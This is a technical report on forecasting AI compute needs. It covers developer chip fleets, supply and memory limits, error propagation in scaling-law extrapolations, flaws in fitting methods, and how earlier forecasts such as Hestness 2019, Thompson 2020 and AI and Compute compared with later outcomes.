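| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

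The width of each interval depends mostly on what the company has disclosed. SpaceXAI mainly uses two data centres that outsiders can study. Google owns far more chips than DeepMind uses, and nobody outside the company knows how it divides them. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind gets 46% of Google's working fleet, with a range of 32–67%, and says that parts of this estimate are guesswork.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million. Adding the lower ends of the intervals gives 4.3 million and adding the upper ends gives 8.8 million, but the five estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the total would lie between about 5.2 and 7.5 million.

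### Whether the chips will exist

A demand forecast fails if it requires more chips than the industry can make and install. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Allowing for a delay of one or two quarters between sale and use, 12 to 16 million of them were running. By the median estimates, the five developers therefore used 38% to 51% of the working fleet. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers, and systems such as those that choose ads.

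Sales figures are estimates too, and most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia, which discloses the most, and least reliable for Amazon's Trainium chips.

New capacity is growing more slowly than the leading developers' fleets. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, was growing much faster. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Broadcom's shipments had doubled in a single quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents.

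OpenAI's capacity, by contrast, grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. A company can outgrow the industry only until it has taken everyone else's share. Epoch AI illustrates this with two companies that together start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple it every year while the total triples. They reach 80% within about five years, or in three if the total grows only 2.5-fold a year. After that, their growth must slow to the industry's pace, or the industry must speed up. Sustaining fourfold growth would require worldwide spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion.

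The world's stock of accelerators tripled in 2025, so about 13 million H100-equivalents were added that year. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the total ever sold will reach 53 million by the end of 2026 and 137 million by the end of 2027. A training run of 10^29 FLOP in 100 days would need 39 million H100s at 30% utilisation, more than a quarter of the total at the end of 2027.

No single site comes close to that. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion, which will have more than twice the capacity of today's largest data centre, to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. On the same assumptions, Hyperion could perform about 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days if none of its accelerators were used for serving. That is ten times the estimated training computation of GPT-6 Astra but less than a tenth of 10^29.

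### Memory supply

A count in H100-equivalents measures only arithmetic, so it cannot show a shortage of memory. Nvidia's Rubin counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents because it performs 8.8 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. Its memory bandwidth is only 5.7 times as high, so for decode with long contexts, 100,000 Rubins would do the work of about 570,000 H100s, although they count as 880,000. The measure understates the H200, which counts as one H100 but has 1.4 times the bandwidth. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index that covers arithmetic, memory and the links between chips.

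Epoch AI found that the fleet's total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and its arithmetic 3.4-fold, so memory has been catching up. The faster growth in capacity for agent work, 4.6-fold against 2.6-fold, is consistent with this. If these trends continue, bandwidth will become a less common bottleneck, and the growth of serving capacity will eventually slow to that of arithmetic.

But the trend depends on the specifications of a few new products. Nvidia's reported cut in Rubin's bandwidth lowers the chip's speed in memory-limited decode by 13% but doesn't change its rating in H100-equivalents. Longer conversations could also offset the gain, because doubling the context doubles both the size of each KV cache and the time needed to read it. A serving forecast should therefore separately calculate how many chips are needed for arithmetic, bandwidth and memory capacity, and use the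 largest number.

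## Estimating the error of an extrapolation

A hardware forecast is a chain of multiplications and divisions, so an error in any estimate passes into the number of chips. These errors have five main sources. A confidence interval, the usual way to state the uncertainty of a fitted curve, covers only one of them:

| Source of error | Example | Does a confidence interval cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Constants fitted to a limited number of runs | The exponent of a learning curve | Yes |
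| The form of the curve | Whether error keeps falling or levels off | No |
| Constants that drift as practice changes | Tokens per parameter, bytes per parameter | No |
| A change of architecture | From recurrent networks to transformers | No |
| Buyers' response to price | Cheaper computation leads companies to buy more | No |

A confidence interval describes how much the fitted constants would vary if researchers repeated the same experiments and fitted the same kind of curve. In a chart in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), the 90% band widens with distance from the largest test run. But the band is valid only if the loss follows a power law and levels off at the assumed floor, the error that scaling cannot remove.

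Published intervals can cover even less. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) resampled its test results 10,000 times to get 95% intervals for the prediction error but kept the fitted laws fixed, so the intervals leave out the error of the fits and the random differences between training runs. Intervals that do include the error of the fit can still miss the measured value. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) predicted an accuracy of 77.7% for one image model, with a 95% interval of 77.1% to 78.3%, and the measured accuracy was 78.4%. One near miss doesn't show that the method is faulty, since one result in twenty should fall outside such an interval.

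### How an error in an exponent spreads

The learning curve gives the growth in data as G = (current error ÷ target error)^(1/|β_g|), so ln G is inversely proportional to the exponent. A small relative error δ in the exponent changes ln G by about δ · ln G, and therefore

relative error in the data ≈ δ · ln G

For a 100-fold projection, ln G is 4.6, and a 1% error in the exponent changes the data requirement by about 4.7%. If the true exponent is 10% closer to zero than the fitted one, the projection rises from 100-fold to 167-fold. For a given percentage error in the exponent, the percentage change in the data requirement depends only on the projected growth, G. A 1% error changes the requirement by 2.3% at 10-fold growth and by 7% at 971-fold growth, the projection for character models.

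For the character models, the projected 971-fold increase in data matches an exponent of −0.09. In the 2017 experiments, Hestness and colleagues measured −0.0936 with plain gradient descent (SGD) and −0.0954 with Adam. The Adam exponent is only 6% steeper than −0.09, but it lowers the projection to about 660-fold, or a third less data.

The exponent for model size, β_p, is also uncertain. It was 0.69 ± 5% for two-layer word models, so a 100-fold increase in data requires 20 to 28 times as many parameters. For four-layer models the exponent was 0.78, which raises the requirement to 36 times as many.

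Switching the optimiser had a larger effect. The character models' β_p rose from 0.78 with SGD to 0.92 with Adam. For 971 times the data, this raises the projected increase in model size from 214-fold to 560-fold. Training FLOPs grow with the product of parameters and data, so their projection also rises by a factor of 2.6. A confidence interval around the SGD exponent would not have indicated this change, because the SGD fit was good and the researchers then fitted results from a different optimiser.

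Errors in the data projection also affect the projected model size. The word model's parameters grow as m^0.68, where m is the amount of data, so its training FLOPs grow as m^1.68. For a projected 100-fold increase in data, a 1% error in β_g changes the projected FLOPs by about 8%, and a 10% error can change them by a factor of 2.4.

### What happens if the curve levels off

The form of the curve can matter far more than its constants. The word models' shards ranged from about 0.8 million to 307 million words, and the target of 2.48 nats per word lies some 250 times further out. A curve with a floor has the form

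error = E + A · m^−b

where E is the floor. The following calculation uses the constants from the two Baidu papers, but neither paper contains it. For each value of E, A and b are chosen so that the curve passes through the same endpoints as the power law, 5.32 nats at the smallest shard and 3.58 at the largest. The last column gives the number of 2019 target chips that would train the model in 90 days at 80% of peak, ignoring limits on memory and communication.

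| Floor E | Exponent b | Gap from the power law mid-range | Words needed | Parameters | Training FLOP | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (power law) | 0.066 | – | 77 billion | 24 billion | 1.1 × 10^22 | 110 |
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.6% | 190 billion | 44 billion | 5 × 10^22 | 520 |
| 2 | 0.124 | 1.7% | 4.5 trillion | 380 billion | 10^25 | 100,000 |

With a floor of 1, the curve differs from the power law by at most about 0.6% within the measured range, but reaching the target takes 2.5 times as much data and 4.6 times as many FLOPs as the power law predicts. With a floor of 2, the difference is still only 1.7%, but the target takes 58 times as much data and about 900 times as many FLOPs.

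These curves would be hard to tell apart using the measurements. In the 2017 study, results for the translation models deviated from their fitted curves by up to 0.6%, and adding two layers to the word models changed their error by 1.5%. Even after extra tuning, the largest word models were at or slightly above the power law. Hestness and colleagues expected further tuning to close the gap, but a curve that is starting to level off would produce the same gap.

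The true floor could be higher than 2, and even close to the target of 2.48, because that target is near the estimated limit for English text. At E = 2.4, the requirement rises to about 17 quadrillion words, although the curve stays within about 2.5% of the power law over the measured range. If the floor is above 2.48, no amount of data will reach the target.

A broken power law, whose slope changes at some size, is even harder to detect. Suppose the word model's exponent fell from 0.066 to 0.05 just beyond the largest shard. Reaching the target would then take about 470 billion words, six times the original projection, and the measurements would show no sign of the change.

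### Where the other errors come from

The step from parameters to FLOPs doesn't have this problem, because FLOPs per parameter follow from the architecture, whereas the exponent of a learning curve comes only from measurements. Extrapolating FLOPs from parameters is reliable as long as the architecture stays the same.

When the architecture changes, the error jumps. Someone who used the LSTM's memory-traffic constant for a transformer would greatly overestimate the traffic, and measuring that constant more precisely wouldn't help. The forecaster can only work through several possible designs and judge how likely each one is.

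Training practice changes more gradually, but it can still cause large errors. For a fixed computation budget, raising the number of tokens per parameter from 20 to 120 makes the model 2.4 times smaller, and training memory ranges from 4 to 18 bytes per parameter. Together, these two choices can change the training memory of a dense model, excluding activations, by a factor of 11, even if the forecaster knows the computation budget exactly.

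How much of the projected hardware anyone buys depends on its price. The 30% rise in GPU rental prices in early 2026, for instance, would reduce what a fixed budget can rent by 23%. When prices fall, the result depends on how strongly buyers respond, which a forecast of a model's needs does not predict. If computation becomes 30% cheaper, a company that keeps its budget constant would buy 43% more of it, while a company whose purchases are inversely proportional to the square of the price would buy about twice as much.

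### How fitting methods change the answer

Researchers used scaling laws for years without checking them very carefully. Leshem Choshen said in MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* that "no one really tested how good they are". Several groups have tested them since 2024, starting with the law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022.

Besiroglu and colleagues, who re-estimated that law, didn't have the raw data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best split between parameters and data in three ways. Two gave about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but the published constants from the third, a direct fit of the loss formula, implied about 70. For the same compute budget, 70 tokens per parameter gives a model of 37 billion parameters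 instead of 69 billion, which would have almost halved a forecast of parameter memory.

The refit agreed with the other two methods. The original fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped too early. Rounding the fitted data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper added further error, raising the data term of the loss by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

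Stopping early also made the confidence interval far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found an 80% interval about 50 times as wide, and calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs. Even across the wider interval, the projected model size varies by only about 11% either way when the budget grows a hundredfold, so this uncertainty mattered less than the mistake in the central estimate.

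The corrected law is fairly robust. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the original paper is consistent with three different parameter counts for its models, which differ by up to 15.2%. All three counts give a compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

The researchers then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying them all by the same number changed the best ratio but not how that ratio changes with scale. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters did more damage, because it changes the smallest models by the largest proportion. Shifts of up to 40 million parameters, when the smallest model had 42 million, produced exponents on model size ranging from 0.199 to 0.481. With a data exponent of 0.366, a hundredfold increase in compute budget would call for 20 times as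 many parameters at the low end of that range and 7 times as many at the high end. Leaving out the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers, causes this kind of error.

Another popular method trains models of different sizes with the same computation, fits a parabola to their losses and takes its lowest point as the best size. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that because the true curve isn't a parabola, this method gives the wrong size even with noise-free measurements, unless the exponents for model size and training data are equal. With Chinchilla's exponents, the error is about 4% if the tested sizes range from a sixteenth of the best size to 16 times it.

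The error can be larger in real experiments. In Meta's published data for Llama 3, many of the tested sizes were also off-centre, and the parabola method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60% compared with a direct fit. Czech and colleagues estimate that a run planned this way would waste 6.5% of its computation. The effect on memory is larger, because 60% more tokens at a fixed budget means 38% fewer parameters, so the forecast of parameter memory would be 38% too low. Loss changes little near the best split, so the split is hard to measure and developers can depart from it with little harm to the model.

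Improving the fitting program can't remove all the ambiguity. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the usual five-constant formula to four published sets of training runs by the standard method of starting from about 3,000 combinations of constants and keeping the best result. They then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest training computation. The fits differed in the computation they predicted for the same target loss by a factor of 14 in one dataset and up to 146 in another.

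Part of that spread came from poor optimisation, since the usual method's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. To separate the two causes, Mlodozeniec and Frei developed an algorithm that divides the possible constants into regions and discards those that provably can't contain a good fit. In a synthetic example, they found two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the minimum, yet one forecast a need for 75 times as much computation as the other. Running this guaranteed search on the four real datasets was impractical, so the ranges for those forecasts come from an ordinary search, and the true ranges are at least as wide.

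### Predictions of runs outside the fit

A direct way to test a law is to predict runs that the researchers didn't use to fit it. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, compared Hoffmann and colleagues' standard loss formula with a version that raises the sum of its parameter and data terms to a power k. This lets the benefit of more data depend on the size of the model. They fitted both to a grid of small runs and tested them on three runs with about ten times the computation of the largest one in the grid:

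| Formula | Average error inside the grid | Average error on the three larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81% | 5.17% |
| With the extra power k | 0.33% | 0.70% |

The standard formula explained more than 99% of the variation inside the grid, so a good fit there did not guarantee a good prediction outside it. The extra constant doesn't always improve predictions this much. On a larger grid from another group, the two formulas' errors for the most distant runs were 2.46% and 2.31%, and on Hoffmann and colleagues' original data the formulas were about equally accurate.

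The two formulas also imply different hardware needs. On the larger grid, at one order of magnitude beyond the data, their optimal token-to-parameter ratios differ about tenfold, which means a 3.2-fold difference in parameters for a fixed budget. Their estimates of the loss floor are 0.45 and 0.03. Videau and colleagues explain that none of the runs were large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determined the total loss but not how much of it would remain at any scale.

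Poor tuning can hide a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best result at each size. With 4 combinations per size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, they saw one, but it extrapolated poorly. They needed 256 to accurately predict the results of larger models, of up to 268 million parameters.

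Small models are harder to tune. Only 7.9% of the settings brought the smallest model close to its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million parameters. Too little tuning therefore tends to make small models look worse than they are, which makes the curve too steep and the estimate of the computation needed too low. Poorly tuned large models, as in the 2017 experiments, have the opposite effect and make the curve too flat.

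Even with good tuning, Lourie and colleagues got very different floors from independent samples of 128 runs, although the fitted curves agreed near the data. When they compared two transformer designs, one eventually overtook the other at large scale if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one.

Some extrapolations have also been very accurate. Marin, a project that develops open language models, trained a series called Delphi with one fixed recipe and published a forecast before its largest run, which trained a 25-billion-parameter model with 10^23 FLOP. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a description of one of the smaller models, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less computation than the run. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) reports five predictions at up to 113 times the largest computation used in the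 fit, with an average error of 0.26% and a maximum of 0.66%.

These results are compatible with the large ranges that Mlodozeniec and Frei found, even though Delphi was one of their four datasets. Marin predicted the loss for a known amount of computation. A hardware forecast that starts from a target accuracy has to predict the computation for a known loss, which is much harder because the curve is so flat. If training always uses the best split, the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^−g, where g = ab/(a + b), and

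relative error in computation ≈ relative error in loss × loss ÷ (g × (loss − E))

With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, g is 0.178 and E is 1.82. At 10^23 FLOP the formula gives a loss of 2.03, which is 0.21 above the floor. A 0.2% error in the loss then corresponds to an error of about 11% in computation. At 10^27 FLOP the loss is only 0.04 above the floor, and the same 0.2% corresponds to an error of roughly 60–70%. At that scale, even a forecast as accurate as Marin's would leave considerable doubt about how many chips a target loss requires.

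Starting from a computation budget avoids this magnification, because the scaling law then only has to divide the budget between parameters and data.

### A procedure for calculating the range

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the errors by running the forecast thousands of times, each time with different values drawn at random for the uncertain inputs. A forecaster can do this as follows:

1. Set aside the largest training runs and fit the learning curve or scaling law to the rest.
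2. Try several forms of curve, and reject those that predict the largest runs badly.
3. Refit the remaining forms to all the runs, many times over, leaving out or repeating some runs at random. Save the complete set of constants from every fit.
4. Draw a form, one of its saved sets of constants, and values for inputs such as bytes per parameter, chip speed and utilisation.
5. Calculate the number of chips, and repeat the draw perhaps 10,000 times.
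6. Report the median and the range that contains 90% of the results.
7. Fix one input at a time at its median and repeat the simulation, to find out which input accounts for most of the range.

Holding out the largest runs in the first step tests extrapolation. Many researchers hold out runs at random instead, but *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that each of those lies between other runs in the fit, so the test measures interpolation. Holding out the largest runs also makes a floor easier to detect. If the 2017 word models had a floor of 2, a power law fitted to the lower half of the measured range on a logarithmic scale would underestimate the error at the largest shard by 3.3%, twice the mid-range gap in the earlier table. With a floor of 1, it would underestimate it by 1.2%.

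Such a test can't extrapolate as far as the forecast does. The word data span a factor of 400, so testing a 250-fold extrapolation would leave a factor of only 1.6 for the fit, which is one or two shards. The forecaster therefore has to keep every form that passes the test. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* used held-out error to choose between a curve with a floor and one without, and the curve with a floor consistently predicted better. That result justifies giving it more weight, but not dropping the alternative when the target is much further away than the test.

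Constants from one fit belong together in the simulation, because drawing them independently would produce many curves that contradict the data. For example, a floor of 2 fits the word data only with the values of A and b fitted with it. Combined with the power law's constants, it would give an error of 5.58 nats at the largest shard, where the fitted value is 3.58.

Other inputs are linked as well. Epoch AI's growth rates multiply training computation by 256 to 1,296 over four years if the rate is the same every year. If the rate varies independently each year, high and low years partly cancel out and the range narrows to 384 to 864. Chip speed and utilisation tend to move in opposite directions, because faster arithmetic leaves a chip waiting longer for memory and the network. Treating speed and utilisation as independent would therefore make the range for the number of chips too wide.

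The next example has only three inputs, with illustrative ranges. The inputs are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the squares of the logarithms add up and no simulation is necessary.

| Input | 90% range around the median | Logarithm of the factor | Square | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | ÷4 to ×4 | 1.39 | 1.92 | 87% |
| Utilisation | 20% to 50% (÷1.6 to ×1.6) | 0.46 | 0.21 | 10% |
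| Chip speed | ÷1.3 to ×1.3 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 3% |
| Number of chips | ÷4.4 to ×4.4 | 1.48 | 2.20 | 100% |

If the median is 15,000 chips, the range is about 3,400 to 66,000. Multiplying the three worst cases would give a factor of 8.2 in each direction, which is too pessimistic because all three are unlikely to occur together. Knowing the exact utilisation would narrow the range only slightly, to between 3,700 and 62,000. Knowing the exact computation would narrow it to between 8,800 and 25,000, so more research on computation would be more useful than more research on utilisation.

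The range is best shown on a logarithmic scale because the errors multiply. An average can be badly misleading. If the three floors in the word-model table are equally likely, the median requirement is 5 × 10^22 FLOP, but the average is 3.4 × 10^24, about 300 times the power law's figure, because almost all of it comes from the highest floor.

When most of the uncertainty comes from one assumption, reporting a separate result for each assumed value is clearer than merging the results into one wide range. For the word model, training takes 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP if the error keeps falling as a power law, and about 10^25 FLOP if it levels off at 2 nats per word.

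## How earlier forecasts compared with what happened

In their 2019 paper, Hestness and colleagues projected every quantity in the method, from training data to the number of chips, so each step can be checked separately. They calculated how large a model would have to be to reach a given accuracy but gave no dates, so the fair test is whether models of roughly that size reached that accuracy.

### The sizes projected in 2019

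The table compares three of the projections with real models built later. All three models are transformers, and none was evaluated on exactly the test that its projection assumed.

| Task | Projected size | Target | Later model | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 23.8 billion parameters, 77 billion words | 2.48 nats per word | Megatron-LM (2019): 8.3 billion parameters, about 30 billion words | 2.38 nats per word |
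| Predicting characters | 146 billion parameters, 3.4 trillion characters | 0.70 bits per character | Chinchilla (2022): 70 billion parameters, about 5.6 trillion characters | About 0.71 bits per character |
| Image classification | 732 million parameters, 103 million images | 5% | ViT-G (2021): 1.8 billion parameters, 3 billion images | 9.5% |

The projections for text were good. Nvidia's Megatron-LM met the word target with about a third of the projected parameters, although its test was easier. It predicted words in whole Wikipedia articles, whereas the 2019 benchmark consists of single sentences in random order, which give much less context. For Chinchilla, the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated gives a loss of 1.98 nats per token, which converts roughly to 0.71 bits per character at four characters per token. Training Chinchilla took about a fifth of the 3 × 10^24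 FLOP that the projected character model would have needed.

The image projection was too optimistic. Google's ViT-G was trained on 29 times the projected number of images, but its error on ImageNet was still nearly twice the 5% target. The projection used a power law in which error keeps falling toward zero, but mislabelled test images limit how low the measured error on ImageNet can go. In 2021 Northcutt and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the test labels are wrong, so even a classifier that recognised every picture correctly would miss the target.

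Developers also built models far larger than the language targets required. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, 15 months after the paper, with 175 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra took about 300 times the computation of the projected character model. Hestness and colleagues expected models to reach hundreds of billions of parameters, and they cited Google's wish to train a trillion parameters on a trillion words. But a method that starts from a target accuracy cannot predict what developers will do once they reach it.

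For the language tasks, the paper estimated that a single accelerator would take 40 to 9,600 years to make one pass through the data, and the researchers thought this called for significant innovation beyond existing ways of dividing the work. At the same 80% of peak speed, the 2019 target chip would have taken about 800 years to train GPT-3. OpenAI trained it on V100s, whose 16-bit matrix units have eight times the peak speed assumed in 2019. Microsoft had built the company a machine with 10,000 GPUs, five times as many as the paper's largest design.

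### The architecture assumption

Transformers replaced recurrent networks in language modelling almost as soon as the paper came out. They had existed since June 2017, but the best models on the paper's word benchmark were still recurrent when Baidu's researchers chose their examples.

The rule of six training FLOPs per parameter per token still held after the design changed to the transformer, and so, by coincidence, did the figure of roughly 12 bytes of memory per parameter. The constants for memory traffic did not hold, because a transformer doesn't reread its parameters for every word. The 69-billion-parameter transformer worked through earlier does over 50 times as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as the paper expected of large language models, so its training can use much faster arithmetic units than the 2019 analysis would have justified.

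### The hardware advice

Hestness and colleagues advised chip designers to greatly increase memory capacity and on-chip cache, and noted that this ran counter to the designs then emerging. Memory capacity has since grown ninefold:

| | V100 (32 GB version) | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Growth since V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 32 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB | 9× |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.9 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 21× |
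| 16-bit arithmetic | 126 TFLOP/s | 990 TFLOP/s | 4,000 TFLOP/s | 32× |
| Memory per TFLOP/s | 0.25 GB | 0.08 GB | 0.07 GB | 0.3× |

The projected word model needs 272 GB of memory for a training step, which fits on one Rubin chip. In 2019 it would have needed nine chips. Cache also grew, from 6 MB on the V100 to 50 MB on the H100.

Designers increased memory, as the paper recommended, but they increased arithmetic speed even more, so a chip now has less than a third as much memory for each unit of arithmetic. Their reasons for adding memory also differed from the paper's, because transformers need it to hold parameters, optimiser state and KV caches. The 2019 advice about on-chip memory would have produced a useful chip for serving, which the paper did not study. It fits serving better than training because decode also rereads the parameters for each new token. Cerebras and Groq, which design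 chips for fast serving, keep a model's parameters entirely in on-chip memory.

### Thompson and colleagues on the limits of deep learning

A year later, in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) extrapolated in a similar way but reached a much gloomier conclusion. They examined 1,058 research papers and compared each model's error with the computation it used. They concluded that progress along current lines was rapidly becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable.

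The forecast starts from a theoretical minimum for the computation needed to reduce error. Error falls at best with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes at least four times as much data. Deep networks work well when they have more parameters than data points, so they also need four times as many parameters. Computation grows with the product of the two, so halving the error takes at least 16 times as much computation, which is the fourth power of the improvement.

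Measured progress took more computation. On ImageNet, computation grew with about the ninth power of the reciprocal of the error rate, with a 95% interval of 7 to 13.9 for the power. Halving the error would take about 500 times as much computation, with a range of 128 to 15,000 times. For most benchmarks, the papers reported too little for this calculation, so the researchers multiplied the number of processors by their speed and running time. This gave a power of about 14 for ImageNet and around 50 for object detection.

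The table gives their projected costs, from the paper's revised version, next to later results.

| Benchmark | Error then | Target | Projected cost | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (classifying images) | 11.5% | 5% | $100 billion | 9.0% (CoCa, 2022) |
| MS COCO (detecting objects) | 46.7% | 30% | $1,000 trillion | 34% (Co-DETR, 2023) |
| SQuAD 1.1 (answering questions) | 4.6% | 2% | $10 million | 4.3% (ANNA, 2022) |

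None of these results meets its target, but they show how well the curves predicted progress toward those targets. The curve for object detection failed most clearly. It implied that lowering the error to 34% would take about 3 million times as much computation, or 3 × 10^29 FLOP, which is about 300 times the training computation of GPT-6 Astra and would cost nearly $3 trillion. Co-DETR, whose main network has 304 million parameters, reached that error with what was obviously far less computation.

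Part of the problem is probably measurement error. Processor time is a crude measure of computation, and random errors in it make the fitted line flatter than the true one. The exponent is one divided by the slope, so a slope near zero produces a very large exponent.

The ImageNet curve was more accurate. It predicts that reducing the error rate from 11.5% to 9% would take about 30 times as much computation. Two years later, Google's CoCa reached 9% after training on 2,048 TPUs for five days, about 2.4 times the computation the paper gave for 11.5%. The prediction was therefore about 12 times too high. Thompson and colleagues had estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in computation, so most of the overestimate comes from leaving their own estimate out of the projection.

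The forecast for SQuAD was too optimistic, even though many developers could have spent $10 million and later models used far more computation than the projected 10^24 FLOP. Human answers have an error of about 9% on this test because people choose slightly different words from a passage, and models had already done better than that. The remaining error comes largely from disagreement among the people who wrote the answers, which more computation cannot remove.

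The forecast cost also depended on the form of the curve. An exponential fitted the data about as well as the power law, but gave a cost of $10^19 instead of $10^11 for reaching 5% error on ImageNet. Thompson and colleagues published both estimates and said they did not expect anyone to carry out these training runs. They meant the numbers to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become.

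On that reading, much of the paper's argument holds. Better results have continued to depend on more computation. The largest known training run grew about 3,000-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra, and as the paper warned, much of the increase came from running more machines for longer. Methods also became far more efficient, which the paper had called necessary for continued progress.

Its economic judgement was premature. The 10^28 operations projected for a 5% error rate on ImageNet would cost about $7 billion on H100s rented at $2.50 an hour, compared with the projected $100 billion. The industry as a whole could now afford even $100 billion, since buyers are spending nearly four times that on accelerators in 2026. Nobody would spend that much on one image benchmark, but buyers do spend it on general models that can do thousands of tasks. Projecting each benchmark separately doesn't account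 for the cost being spread across those tasks.

### "AI and Compute" and its critics

The growth rate that worried Thompson and colleagues, about tenfold a year, came from *AI and Compute*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published at OpenAI in May 2018. They plotted the computation used in the largest training runs since 2012 and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown 11.5-fold a year. They didn't forecast when the trend would end, but argued against being confident that it would stop soon.

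It stopped almost at once. The largest run on their chart was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of October 2017, at about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Extending the trend from there gives:

| Date | Trend | Largest known run | Trend too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10^23 | 280× |
| April 2022 | 10^28 FLOP | PaLM, 2.5 × 10^24 | 3,800× |
| July 2025 | 3 × 10^31 FLOP | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 55,000× |
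| September 2026 | 5 × 10^32 FLOP | GPT-6 Astra, 9.4 × 10^26 | 500,000× |

The trend ends on AlphaGo Zero, which is a poor base for extrapolation because it used far more computation than other systems of its time. This makes the forecast look worse than it otherwise might. Even Epoch AI's growth rate of fivefold a year, applied from AlphaGo Zero, would overshoot GPT-6 Astra's computation by a factor of nearly 300.

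The larger mistake concerns money. Between 2012 and 2018, researchers moved from a couple of graphics cards to clusters of specialised chips. Thompson and colleagues illustrate the change with image classifiers. AlexNet trained on 2 GPUs in 2012, ResNeXt-101 on 8 in 2017, and NoisyStudent on about 1,000 TPUs in 2019. A laboratory can make that move quickly because the first steps are cheap. If a dollar buys 40% more computation each year, increasing computation 11.5-fold a year requires spending to rise more than eightfold a year. At that rate, a run that cost $10 million in 2018 would have cost about $45 billion in 2022 and $3 trillion in 2024.

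As early as July 2018, Ryan Carey of AI Impacts, a forecasting project, calculated that costs would end the trend within 3.5 to 10 years. In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) considered cost, chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors. They expected the trend to last at most a few more years and suspected that it had already begun to slow.

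CSET was right about the slowdown, which was already well under way when its report came out. But from PaLM, three months after the report, to GPT-6 Astra, the record for training computation still rose 3.8-fold a year, a 370-fold increase in total. CSET's broader conclusion was that AI could not rely exclusively on more computing power over the next decade. That is hard to score because developers improved their methods and enlarged their training runs at the same time. Anyone who took it to mean that large runs were nearly over would have been wrong.

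### The chip forecast behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development. In the scenario's hardware forecast, *Compute Forecast* (2025), Romeo Dean estimated that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

Dean started from the supply chain. He expected that each year chips would become 1.35 times as efficient for their size and manufacturers would produce 1.65 times as much chip area, which together make about 2.25-fold annual growth. He predicted two bottlenecks: the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory on AI accelerators. He thought raw capacity for both would double each year, but that harder manufacturing would use up part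 of the gain.

Adding up his yearly production gives a total that can be set against Epoch AI's count of chips sold:

| H100-equivalents | Dean's forecast | From Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Made by end of 2024 | 9 million | 7 million |
| Made by end of 2025 | 20 million | 20 million |
| In use at end of 2025 | 18 million | 12–16 million |
| Made by end of 2026 | 45 million | 53 million, if sales grow 2.5-fold a year |
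| Made by end of 2027 | 105 million | 137 million, on the same assumption |

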